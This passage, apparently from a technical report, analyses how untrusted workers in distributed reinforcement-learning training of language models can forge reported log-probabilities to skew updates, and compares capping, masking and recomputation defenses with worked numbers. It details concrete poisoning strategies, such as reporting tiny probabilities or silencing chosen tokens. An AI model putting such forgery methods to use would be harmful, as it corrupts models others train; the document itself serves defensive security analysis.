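This resembles an effect that Fanucci and El Hassani derive for trainers with no correction. With a constant advantage, such a trainer moves its logits in proportion to q − p, where q is the sampler's distribution and p is its own. It learns to imitate the sampler whether or not the sampler's choices are better. With false reports, the update has the same form, but q is replaced by the distribution proportional to π·exp(−e). In the example, that distribution gives "thus" a probability of two thirds and "so" one third. The worker can therefore choose the distribution that the trainer imitates without sampling from it. If the advantage is negative, the update pushes the model away from that distribution.

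If a worker generates text with a model that needs less compute and passes the text off as the right model's, the target is the substitute model's own distribution, provided the trainer's weights haven't changed since.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which makes the advantages of the 16 answers add up to zero. This doesn't remove the constant part at a given point in the text, because the advantages there need not add up to zero. Once an answer contains a correct derivation, nearly every continuation is right, so nearly every next word gets a positive advantage. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, prove a version of this for trainers that truncate, mask or clip the ratio. Subtracting the group average still cancels the constant part if the trainer uses one weight per answer, but with one weight per token it leaves an extra term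 equal to the covariance between the reward and the sum of the leftover pushes along the answer.

They don't consider false reports. However, their token-level proof requires only that each weight depend on nothing but the token and the text before it, so it also holds for report errors that meet this condition, but not for errors that a worker chooses based on the finished answer.

Their remedy for honest systems, score centering, doesn't help here either. It subtracts the average weighted gradient over all the tokens the worker could have drawn, which the trainer computes using the worker's reported probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If the ratio is unlimited, each reported probability cancels, because it appears once as the probability of drawing the token and once in the denominator of that token's ratio. The computed average is then exactly zero whatever the worker sent, so the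 trainer subtracts nothing and the bias stays.

### Evidence from false propensities in advertising and medicine

Other fields have long divided by recorded probabilities. A website that shows advertisements at random can log the probability of each one, called its propensity, and later estimate how much a different selection rule would have earned. The method, inverse propensity scoring, weights each logged reward by one over its propensity. Statisticians call this setting a contextual bandit, in which the website makes one choice per visitor and receives a reward only for that choice.

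Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derived how wrong propensities affect such estimates. They define an error δ = 1 − p/p̂, where p is the true propensity and p̂ the recorded one, and show that the bias is the average of the expected reward times δ. In the notation above, p/p̂ is exp(−e), so the bias is the same as if every reward were multiplied by exp(−e). Recording propensities at half their true value doubles the estimate. By their variance formula, the part of the noise due to weighting grows with the square of the factor, so halving the propensities quadruples that part.

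They also propose a doubly robust estimator as a defense against honest errors. It predicts each reward and applies the weight only to the difference between the prediction and the outcome, so the bias becomes the prediction's error times δ. If the true average reward is 0.5, halving the propensities raises the ordinary estimate to 1.0, while a doubly robust estimate whose predictions are all off by 0.1 is wrong by only 0.1. GRPO's group average is a crude prediction of this kind because it uses one number for all answers to a prompt. With four right answers out of 16, it predicts 0.25, which is off by 0.75 for every right answer, so false weights still affect much of the reward. A network trained to predict rewards token by token could do better, but GRPO was designed to avoid training one.

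The theorem assumes that the recorded propensities don't depend on the outcomes. That is reasonable for a website's own logs, but not for a worker that can score an answer before reporting its probability. In the opening-word example, the total can reverse because the worker breaks this assumption.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) allows the recorded number to be any positive value, even infinity, which gives its data point a weight of zero. A trainer that accepts log-probabilities above zero likewise has no floor on its ratio. The paper also bounds the weights by refusing recorded numbers below some minimum. A minimum of 0.01 keeps every token's ratio at or below 100, but by the influence formula, a worker with 5% of the data can still contribute up to 84% of the push.

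*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work on deliberate manipulation. It tests attacks on five estimators, using simulated cancer and HIV treatment and three control tasks. The attacker knows the whole dataset and the estimation method, and makes small changes to the data points that most influence the result. It changes only descriptions of the state, such as a patient's measurements. The estimator infers the propensities from the data, so the attacker can distort them only indirectly, and the experiments include no forged propensities.

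Their best-known number is also weak evidence about importance weighting. They report errors above 340% in the HIV simulation after corrupting 3% to 5% of the states, but the matching entry in their results is for a method that uses no importance weights. The largest error in that simulation among methods that rely on weights alone was about 2%. Better evidence comes from the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where an estimator that multiplies weights over time without normalizing them was off by billions of percent.

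This happened even though Lobo and colleagues had put a minimum of 0.01 on every inferred propensity. They point out that an attacker can push the propensities at many steps toward the minimum at once, which makes the product of the ratios grow. If the policy under evaluation always takes the logged action, ten steps at the minimum give a weight of 10²⁰. A trainer that limits each reported probability but multiplies the ratios over a whole answer is vulnerable in the same way.

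Estimators that divide by the sum of the weights had much smaller errors, below 1% in four of the five simulations. In the fifth, where a car has to climb a hill, one of them was off by 100% and the other by 47% to 99%. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalizing reduces the importance of any single data point. That explanation applies to an attacker who makes small changes to scattered points, but a worker that inflates all its weights a hundredfold still has 84% of the total weight after normalization.

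Their attacker also has to keep each change small to avoid detection, which a worker doesn't have to do if the trainer runs no checks. But a worker has access only to its own rollouts, so it can't pick the most influential points in the batch. A poisoned evaluation produces one wrong estimate, whereas a poisoned update changes the model that generates the next batch. Neither the bandit theorems nor these experiments cover that feedback.

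## Choosing a rule that limits the ratio

Without a limit on the ratio, a worker that supplies 1% of the data can influence training as much as all the others combined. Few trainers leave the ratio unlimited, because honest rollouts also produce extreme values occasionally, and these can ruin a run. Most trainers cap the ratio, drop tokens whose ratio falls outside a band, or drop whole answers. These rules were designed to keep training stable, not to stop lying workers, but their formulas show how each one affects a forged report.

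The rules are easiest to compare by their gradient weight, the number that multiplies A∇log π for one token after applying the rule. With no limit, the weight is the ratio r, because ∇r = r∇log π.

### Some caps silence a token and others saturate it

Suppose a trainer caps the ratio at 2, and a token arrives with a ratio of 100. The software may differentiate through the capped ratio:

$$\min(r,\,2)\,A$$

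This expression equals 2A and stays at 2A when the model changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. The cap has silenced the token. Alternatively, the software can treat the capped ratio as a fixed number and multiply the token's log-probability by it:

$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(r,\,2)\big)\,A\,\log\pi$$

Here sg is the stop-gradient operation (`.detach()` in PyTorch), which treats its argument as a constant during differentiation. The gradient weight is now 2, so the cap limits the token's contribution to the gradient without reducing it to zero.

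Below the cap, both versions give a weight of r, so they differ only at the large ratios that matter for forgery. Under a saturating cap, a worker doesn't need to be precise, because any report that is low enough gets exactly the maximum weight. Under a silencing cap, a report that is too low gives the token zero weight, so a worker that wants a large weight has to guess how far the trainer's model has moved since the token was sampled. But a silencing cap also lets the worker delete any token it likes.

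A published formula may not show which kind of cap a system uses. The objective in Prime Intellect's *Async* page multiplies the advantage by the smaller of the ratio and a limit δ, with no log-probability and no stop-gradient. As written, it gives every token above δ zero gradient, but code that uses the same expression as a fixed weight would still train on those tokens, with their weight capped at δ. Li argues that the stop-gradient is mathematically necessary in a loss that contains log π, because the ratio is a correction factor and the trainer shouldn't optimize it. Without the stop-gradient, an uncapped token gets the weight r(1 + log π), which is negative if π is below 0.37, so a missing `.detach()` would reverse the update for every such token even without an attacker.

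### PPO clipping and INTELLECT-2's second bound

PPO and GRPO use this objective for each token, usually with ε = 0.2:

$$\min\big(r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The software differentiates through the clipped ratio, so this rule can set a token's gradient to zero. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, writes out the mask that the formula implies. A token's weight is 0 if its advantage is positive and its ratio r exceeds 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and r is below 0.8. Otherwise, the weight is r.

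PPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the direction of the token's advantage. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 100 seems to have moved a long way in the wrong direction, so PPO keeps the full weight of 100 to push it back down. That makes sense if the ratio is real, but it also means PPO doesn't limit large ratios that a worker has forged for tokens in low-scoring answers.

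INTELLECT-2 added an upper bound, δ = 4, to close this gap:

$$\min\big(\min(r,\,\delta)\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Jaghouar and colleagues set δ well above 1.2 to allow large updates away from bad answers while excluding ratios of a hundred or more. In this formula, too, a token over the bound gets no weight, so a token with a ratio of 100 gets a weight of 0, not 4. The bound removed the worst spikes in their runs, but training was still unstable. On 32-billion-parameter models, gradient norms kept rising, and so did the share of clipped tokens. Limiting the gradient norm to between 0.05 and 0.1 delayed the instability but didn't eliminate it.

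### Truncation

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) treats min(r, C) as a constant weight when computing the gradient, so the weight saturates at C. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed it for language models after finding that generation and training software could assign the same token very different probabilities, 1 in one and 0 in the other. Li lists 1.5 to 5 as typical values of C for token-level ratios.

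MiniMax's Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO) has nearly the same effect:

$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A\,\log\pi$$

The MiniMax team set ε_low so high that the lower limit never applied, and tuned only the upper limit. The company used CISPO again for its next generation of models, as *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes.

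Yu and colleagues, whose measurements of honest mismatch came up earlier, proposed calibrated importance sampling in September 2026. Its cap depends on p, the trainer's own probability for the token:

$$\min\big(r,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With the default λ = 2.3, the cap is 2.61 for a token at 0.30 and 1.12 for a token at 0.95. (The rule also keeps 1−p from going below 0.005, so that the cap doesn't act on rounding error.) This calibrated cap is not clearly better against forgery than a fixed cap of 2, whatever its merits for honest data. The worker can't change p, the trainer's own probability, and the ratio can't fall below it, so a token at 0.95 always has a weight between 0.95 and 1.12. But such a token hardly moves the model anyway, because each unit of weight changes its logit by only 0.05. For tokens below 0.565, where the gradients are larger, the calibrated cap is looser than the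 fixed one.

A cap on the ratio in one term of the loss also doesn't limit it in other terms. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye et al., 2026) adds a penalty that keeps the model close to the behavior policy, and the penalty's gradient contains r log r, where r is the ratio. At a ratio of 100, r log r is about 460, which is multiplied by the penalty's coefficient and pushes the token's probability down whatever its advantage. The paper makes a separate cap on the ratio in the penalty optional, but an operator with untrusted workers would need it. A cap of 2 reduces the 460 to 1.4.

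### Masking

IcePop, a rule from the developers of the Ring models, keeps a token's ratio as its weight if the ratio lies in a band and sets the weight to 0 otherwise:

$$\mathcal{M}(r)=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } \alpha\le r\le\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

INTELLECT-3 used masking with a band from 0.5 to 5. Senghaas and colleagues preferred masking to a saturating cap to avoid noise from excessive ratios.

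They also drop a whole rollout if any of its tokens has a ratio below 0.00001. A worker can't easily trigger this by over-reporting, because even a reported probability of 1 only lowers the ratio to the trainer's own probability for that token, which would have to be below 0.00001. If the trainer accepts positive log-probabilities, however, one false value is enough to remove the rollout. The trainer applies the mask after computing the advantages, so the dropped rollout's score still affects the group's average.

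The current default loss in prime-rl limits the difference between the two probabilities to 0.1, not their ratio. For a token at 0.30, this allows ratios from 0.75 to 1.5, which is stricter than INTELLECT-3's band. But for a token at 0.05, a worker can report 0.0001 and still pass, which makes the ratio 500. The ratio has no upper limit for tokens with a probability of 0.1 or less, so an operator with untrusted workers should add a cap on it.

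### Decoupled PPO

Decoupled PPO combines the two ratios of verl's decoupled mode:

$$w\cdot\min\big(r' A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r',\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad w=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}}{\mu},\quad r'=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{start}}}$$

PPO clipping applies to r′, which contains only the trainer's own numbers. The worker's report enters through w, outside the clip, so clipping does nothing against a false report in this design, whatever the sign of the advantage. Only a separate cap or mask on w can limit the damage. A cap on w always saturates, because w contains no quantity that the trainer is currently optimizing. In verl, the useful limit is the configurable threshold. Li's guide describes a built-in clamp at exp(20), or about 500 million, but it only prevents numerical overflow.

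### One forged token under each rule

Suppose the true sampling probability and the trainer's current probability are both 0.30. An honest report gives a ratio of 1, while forged reports of 0.10, 0.003 and 0.90 give ratios of 3, 100 and 0.33. The table lists the gradient weight each rule would produce if the trainer used the reported values, which INTELLECT-2's trainer did not do.

| Rule | Report 0.30 | Report 0.10 | Report 0.003 | Report 0.90 |
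|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping, positive advantage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| PPO clipping, negative advantage | 1 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Two-sided clipping, positive advantage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Two-sided clipping, negative advantage | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking outside 0.5 to 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| prime-rl's current default mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient cap of 2 (TIS, CISPO) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
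| Calibrated importance sampling | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.33 |
| Decoupled PPO with no cap on w | 1 | 3 | 100 | 0.33 |

The rules in all but two rows of the table prevent a weight of 100, so the crude attack of reporting tiny probabilities becomes much less effective. Two-sided clipping allows weights of up to 1.2 for positive advantages and 4 for negative ones. By the influence formula, these weights give a worker with 5% of the data 5.9% and 17% of the total push, respectively. Within a group the advantages add up to zero, so if the answers are equally long, right and wrong answers carry the same total push before weighting. A worker that knows how its answers scored can then reach an average weight of 2.6 and an influence of 12%. A cap of 2 allows an influence of 9.5%, and a mask with an upper limit of 5 allows 21%. Without any limit, a weight of 100 gave the same worker 84%.

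Under the clipping rules, a worker can bias training without knowing its scores. If it reports every probability at a third of the true value, every ratio is 3. Clipping then removes the positive pushes from its right answers, while its wrong answers get triple weight. In the group with four right answers out of 16, the negative pushes add up to about −20.8. A word that appears in the same context in all 16 answers would get a total push of zero from an honest group, but here it becomes less likely. The constant error therefore biases training against whatever the worker's answers have in common, whereas without a limit on the ratio it would only rescale the worker's data.

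### Rules that act on whole answers

A token-level limit doesn't control how far the whole answer has drifted. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection to PPO clipping and masks entire answers that leave the trusted region. Li and Liu show that the variance of the exact whole-answer ratio can grow exponentially with length, so trainers that use this ratio limit it too. verl can either cap the product of the token ratios or drop the answer if the product is too large. Typical caps are between 2 and 10.

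Capping or masking the product of the token ratios lets small errors have a large effect. In a 1,000-token answer whose true ratio is 1, reporting every log-probability 0.0007 nats too low doubles the product. With a saturating cap of 2, the worker gets the maximum weight on every token, using errors that would not matter under a token-level rule. With masking at 2, a slightly larger error removes the answer.

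A filter on the geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because averaging can hide one large error. Li gives 0.999 to 1.001 as typical bounds. In a 10,000-token answer, these allow the log-ratios to sum to about 10 nats, and the worker can put all of that on a single token, giving it a ratio of about 22,000. Li recommends combining a geometric filter with a token-level cap, which would limit that token's weight to the cap, whereas uncapped token weights would leave it at about 22,000.

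The worker can also offset errors of opposite sign in the geometric mean. verl has another filter that prevents this, called K3, which averages the following quantity over the answer's tokens:

$$r-\log r-1$$

K3 is never negative, so errors on different tokens can't cancel. At the strictest threshold Li suggests, 0.001, a 10,000-token answer can pass with one token at a ratio of about 14. At the loosest, 0.01, the limit is about 106. Both limits are much tighter than the 22,000 the geometric mean allows, so K3 is the better whole-answer filter against forgery, but it is still too loose to replace a cap on each token.

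The *Training Inference Mismatch* page for the training library Swift describes an optional mask that drops an answer only if its advantage is negative and the gap between the policies exceeds a threshold. The mask uses the log-probabilities from generation if they are available, so a worker could forge them to create a large gap and keep training from making a bad answer less likely.

### What the experiments with honest data found

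Li's guidance comes closest to a security argument for any of these rules. It recommends dropping answers rather than capping their ratios if the high-ratio tail is "toxic", meaning that it contains garbage or adversarial samples. This works if the adversary's samples have extreme ratios, but a worker that reports its own probabilities can choose them to keep the ratio within the limits.

The experiments concern instability, not forgery. Bai and colleagues found that the full ratio produced extreme gradients. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) began working on whole-answer masking after four runs with a 14-billion-parameter model collapsed, including some that trained only on fresh data. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncation improved training and kept it stable when the generation software used heavily compressed weights.

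*Every Step Evolves* (2025) compares IcePop with truncation and plain GRPO on Ring-mini-2.0, a model with 16.8 billion parameters. IcePop raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by more than 14% from a base of 63%, and it beat truncation by about 6% in relative terms. On the much larger Ring-1T, gradient norms and software mismatch rose quickly under plain GRPO, while IcePop kept the run stable.

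Yu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems, three times per method, and changed only how they handled mismatch between the two programs. The figures are average percent accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
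| Exact ratio, no limit | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Token-level truncation | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Whole-answer truncation | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| Whole-answer masking | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| GSPO (clipped geometric mean) | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

Calibrated importance sampling has the highest accuracy on all three models, but it leads the best alternative by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is about as much as accuracy varies between training runs. The order of the other methods changes from model to model. GSPO is second on the largest model but last on the smallest, where it scores slightly below the model before any reinforcement learning.

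Other results are just as inconsistent. Senghaas and colleagues, who were using CISPO at the time, saw GSPO's reward collapse in an early test with a lag of eight steps. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried several corrections on a 4-billion-parameter model that collapsed after about 300 steps without them. Most only delayed the collapse, which was then more complete, and only token-level truncation prevented it. This fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' case for whole-answer masking, although Yingru Li is an author of both papers. The 2025 post now carries a notice that a revised version limits its claims to the runs that support them.

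This evidence is too weak to favor one rule for all systems. The differences in performance when machines report honestly are mostly small and unstable, so an operator can reasonably give weight to how well each rule resists forgery.

### Narrow limits also remove honest data

An operator who tightens the limits to reduce the remaining influence can also lose the gradient from honest tokens. In the running example, an honest worker drew a token at probability 0.20 and the trainer now gives it 0.30, so the ratio is 1.5. If the advantage is positive, PPO clipping at 1.2 removes the token's gradient. The mask from 0.5 to 5 and the cap of 2 both leave the gradient unchanged.

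Clipping affects rare tokens most, because a small change in their probability is a large change in the ratio. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has a ratio of 2. The MiniMax team noticed that words a model uses to recheck its reasoning, such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", started out with low probabilities. The trainer made 16 updates per batch, but PPO clipping excluded these words after the first, so they had little chance to become more common. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit on the ratio, helped less than the team had hoped. CISPO keeps such tokens in the update, and on a 32-billion-parameter model it matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many training steps.

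A tight saturating cap can be worse than no correction. When Yu and colleagues lowered the truncation cap from 2 to 1.13 on their smallest model, average accuracy fell from 31.40% to 8.88%, below the untrained base model's 28.93%. The lower cap affected only 4.3% of tokens, but these were mostly tokens the model was unsure about. Reducing staleness wouldn't have helped, because the capped ratios came from software differences at identical weights.

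Raising small weights can also harm training. When Yu and colleagues raised every weight to at least (1+p)/2, where p is again the trainer's probability, accuracy fell to 6.01%. A lower limit would have helped against forgery, because it stops a worker from pushing a token's weight below that limit by over-reporting the token's sampling probability. But ratios below 1 contributed only 0.04% of the variance in their measurements, so there was little to gain from limiting them on honest data.

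A limit on the product of the token ratios over a whole answer also removes long answers first, because honest drift adds up over their tokens. The model then learns mostly from short answers, even if the long ones are just as good, which Li calls context collapse. The limits have to be wide enough for honest drift and honest mismatch, and a dishonest worker can push the ratio all the way to those limits.

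### What a false report can still do

The earlier example with "thus" and "so", two equally good words with a probability of 0.5 each, shows how much a worker can still bias training under each rule. For each rule, the worker picks the reports that favor "thus" most. The table shows the total change to the logit of "thus" over 1,000 draws, before the trainer's model has changed. For comparison, honest data would produce a change of +500 if "thus" were always right, with an advantage of +1, and "so" were always wrong, with an advantage of −1.

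| Rule | Both words have advantage +1 | Both words have advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | +300 | unlimited |
| Two-sided clipping | +300 | +1,000 |
| Masking outside 0.5 to 5 | +1,250 | +1,250 |
| prime-rl's current default mask | +312 | +312 |
| Stop-gradient cap of 2 | +375 | +375 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | +412 | +412 |

Under the wide mask, the worker reports 0.10 for every "thus", which gives it a weight of 5, and less than 0.10 for every "so", which masks it. The trainer is then pushed more strongly toward "thus" than if the word really were the better choice. The saturating cap of 2 allows a weaker push because the worker can't remove "so" entirely. It can only reduce the weight of "so" to 0.5, by reporting a probability of 1.

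Silencing also avoids the natural floor on the ratio. If a worker reports a probability of 0.10 for a token whose probability is 0.95, the ratio is 9.5 and the mask removes the token. The worker can therefore keep one passage of an answer out of training while the rest counts normally. Withholding an answer is much less precise, because it removes the whole answer.

For untrusted workers whose reports enter the loss, a stop-gradient cap of about 2 on each token is therefore a better starting point than a wide mask. It limits a worker with 5% of the data to less than a tenth of the total push, and the worker can't use it to delete tokens. prime-rl's default mask is comparable for common tokens but needs an added cap for rare ones. This recommendation is based on the formulas, so an operator should still check that honest training works with the chosen cap.

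Limiting the ratio does not help against a worker that saves compute by generating tokens with a different model and reports the right model's log-probabilities. Its ratios are close to 1, so every rule here gives its tokens nearly full weight.

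## Recomputing log-probabilities on trusted nodes

Limiting the ratio reduces the damage a false log-probability can do, but the false number still enters the update. The trainer can keep it out by recomputing each token's log-probability on its own machines. A worker then can't change the weight of its tokens by misreporting, so a worker that supplies 5% of the data contributes about 5% of the total update.

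The trainer can recompute log-probabilities with the start-of-step policy, which it already has in memory, or with the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) that generated the rollout, which it may have deleted. People call both recomputation, but the two methods correct for different things and require different resources.

### Recomputing with the start-of-step policy

In the running example, this procedure gives a ratio of 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, whatever the worker reports. The ratio is 1.2 instead of 1.5 because it leaves out the updates between generation and the start of the step. INTELLECT-2 used this procedure.

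If the trainer makes only one update per batch, the start-of-step policy is the current policy, so every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. The update for each token is then A∇log π, the same as with no correction. Reliquary's trainer runs with a ratio of 1 for this reason, and Fanucci and El Hassani note that recomputation does not remove the pull toward the sampler's distribution. An assessor should therefore treat such a system as uncorrected, even if it is described as recomputing old log-probabilities.

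Recomputation also gives wrong values if the trainer processes different tokens from the ones the worker sampled. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) warn in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that converting tokens to text and back can change the sequence, so the worker should send token IDs. The trainer also has to apply the worker's sampling settings. For example, top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

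### Recomputing with the generating checkpoint

If the trainer runs the tokens through the checkpoint that generated them, it recovers a value close to 0.20 and gets the correct ratio of 1.5. This corrects for staleness without using the worker's number, but the trainer has to keep old checkpoints, know which one generated each token, and run an extra forward pass.

Storage is manageable if the lag is short. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept the last five checkpoints, about 310 GB in total at 62 GB each, and discarded older ones partly because the system usually rejected rollouts from them. The weights needed to recompute log-probabilities for a two-step-old rollout were therefore still on the project's own servers.

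Identifying the checkpoint is harder, because the version label may also come from the worker. Suppose three stored versions give a token probabilities of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25, and the current policy gives it 0.30. A worker that chooses the label can set the ratio to 1.5, 1.36 or 1.2. The differences between stored checkpoints limit the forgery, but per-token labels would let the worker pick the most useful version for every token. The trainer can prevent that by assigning each worker a version and checking that the worker used it, for instance with INTELLECT-2's activation proofs.

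### The cost of the extra pass

A common estimate is that a forward pass takes 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token and training takes 6, because the backward pass takes about twice as many as the forward pass. (For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for a token count.) An extra forward pass over every token therefore adds about a third to the training compute. Some trainers, including INTELLECT-2's, save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass. Training then takes about 8 operations, so the extra pass adds about a quarter.

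For a 32-billion-parameter model and a batch of 4,096 rollouts that average 10,000 tokens (41 million tokens in total), the extra pass to recompute log-probabilities takes 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and training takes 7.9 × 10¹⁸. On GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations per second, recomputation takes 1.8 GPU-hours and training takes 5.5. These estimates leave out the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the text, so they are too low for very long answers.

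The extra compute is a smaller share of the whole system's total. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as much compute as training, so an extra third of the training compute would add about 6% to the total. However, the trusted machines would have to do this extra work, and the operator has to provide those machines.

Recomputing with the start-of-step policy takes less compute. With one update per batch, it needs no separate pass, because the training pass already produces the log-probabilities. With eight updates per batch, the first eighth of the data also needs no separate pass.

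A system that already verifies rollouts can recompute log-probabilities at the same time. INTELLECT-2's validators ran submitted text through the checkpoint that should have generated it to reconstruct the activations, and the same pass could have produced that checkpoint's log-probabilities with little extra compute. However, the validators checked only random subsets of the data, so the rest would still have needed a pass.

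### Rollouts that span several versions

If new weights arrive in the middle of an answer, the trainer needs several forward passes, because each checkpoint has to process the part it generated and all the text before it. If k versions each generated an equal share of the answer, the passes together cover (k + 1)/2 times its length. With five versions, that is three full passes, or 6 operations per parameter per token, which doubles the training compute.

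Recomputing log-probabilities on a trusted node may not reproduce the worker's values exactly. Generation software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid processing them again. If it keeps those results after loading new weights, the probabilities of later tokens depend on both the old and new weights, so no single checkpoint reproduces them.

Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, study what happens when the trainer no longer has the weights it needs. Like *Stale but Stable*, they separate the part of the ratio due to software from the part due to changed weights:

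$$\frac{\pi}{\mu}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{software}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Here π_old is the checkpoint that generated the tokens, run in the training software. Many trainers apply a tight symmetric limit to the software factor, to remove numerical errors, and ordinary PPO clipping to the staleness factor. If a later checkpoint replaces π_old, the product stays the same, but some of the staleness moves into the software factor, and the tight limit then removes tokens because they are old.

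They describe three ways to get the exact values:

- The trainer can store past checkpoints and reload them. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this took 40 GB of memory and 25 seconds of extra time. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it took 76 GB and 150 seconds.
- A separate set of machines can hold the old model and compute its log-probabilities while the trainer works on updates. This shortened the training stage by 7% with one division of the machines and lengthened it by 7% with another.
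- The system can interrupt all rollouts just before each update, compute log-probabilities for the unfinished answers with the weights it is about to replace, and then resume.

The third option works poorly with untrusted workers. Guan and colleagues run the computation on the generation machines during the pause, but an operator can't trust a stranger's computer with that work. A pause also requires every worker to switch versions at about the same time, whereas INTELLECT-2 took 14 minutes on average to broadcast its weights.

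They also test less resource-intensive substitutes for the old checkpoint. Some systems interpolate between the current probability and the one the worker reports. The result still depends on the report, though the code may look like it recomputes the probability. With a current probability of 0.30, the geometric midpoint is 0.245 for an honest report of 0.20 and 0.173 for a false report of 0.10. The false report therefore raises the ratio of the current probability to the midpoint from 1.22 to 1.73.

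A safer substitute is a running average of the trainer's own recent weights. Guan and colleagues center the average on the middle of the expected lag and reset it to the current weights when limits on the ratios exclude more than 10% of tokens. The method took 8 GB and 8 seconds for the smaller model, and 15 GB and 34 seconds for the larger.

They trained both models on tasks that involve tools and simulated customers, with rollouts at most three versions old. The table gives the unweighted average of their success rates over five test sets, in percent.

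| Reference used for the old policy | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Later version that the trainer still had | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| Interpolation with the worker's value | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Running average of trainer weights | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| Exact generating checkpoint | 44.2 | 47.8 |

The exact checkpoint scored about five points higher than the later version on each model, which is evidence that using the right checkpoint matters even at a short lag. But these systems also used the workers' honest log-probabilities to filter out software differences. An operator who stops using the workers' reports loses that filter, so the scores don't directly apply to that setup.

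### Evidence on leaving staleness uncorrected

A small-scale test before INTELLECT-2's main run found no loss of reward at lags of up to four steps. It used the framework that recomputed log-probabilities from the policy at the start of the step. But the test compared only reward curves, and a good reward curve is weak evidence of stability.

Fanucci and El Hassani trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with noise added to the sampler's weights and a lag of four updates, and did not correct for the resulting mismatch. Their trainer made one update per batch, so recomputing with the start-of-step policy would have produced the same updates. After 120 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the run had a higher reward than a reference run without mismatch, 0.791 to 0.778. But its entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are, had fallen to 0.22, compared with 0.35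 for the reference. A longer run with the same settings collapsed at step 184. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, two runs collapsed at steps 41 and 44.

When an ordinary 8-bit sampler replaced the artificial noise, with the lag still at four, the uncorrected run didn't collapse in 120 steps and reached a reward of 0.816, higher than the reference. This doesn't show that the 8-bit run would have stayed stable, because the run with artificial noise also looked good at that point.

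They also used a 9-billion-parameter model to measure how much staleness changes the gradient's direction. They took the cosine between the uncorrected gradient and one that used the sampler's true probabilities to mask extreme ratios and remove the pull toward the sampler. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction.

| Lag in updates | Cosine with the corrected gradient | Expected pull toward the sampler (arbitrary units) |
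|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | not reported |
| 1 | 0.98 | 59,000 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 87,000 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 418,000 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 900,000 |

At a lag of eight, the cosine was 0.61, an angle of about 53 degrees, so much of the update went in a different direction. But in a second stretch of training, the pull at the same lag was only a sixth as strong, and the uncorrected gradient stayed closer to the corrected one than the gradient from the paper's own method did. The harm therefore doesn't depend only on the number of updates.

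The learning rate explains part of the difference between systems. Li and colleagues plotted drift against the learning rate times the number of steps, and runs at two learning rates followed the same curve. INTELLECT-2's main run used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, so by this measure the 16 updates between generation and first use equal about 2.4 updates at Fanucci and El Hassani's rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. That would put INTELLECT-2 near the harmless end of the table, though the comparison is rough because the models and batch sizes differ.

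Li and colleagues tested the start-of-step reference much more harshly. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps without updating the sampler's weights. The deviation in the table is the distance from a model trained on fresh data, divided by the typical distance between two models trained on fresh data.

| Method with a stale sampler | Deviation | Test accuracy |
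|---|---|---|
| Training on fresh data | 1 | 46.5% |
| PPO with start-of-step reference | 699 | 0.0% |
| PPO without clipping | 534 | 0.0% |
| No correction, one update per batch | 345 | 0.2% |
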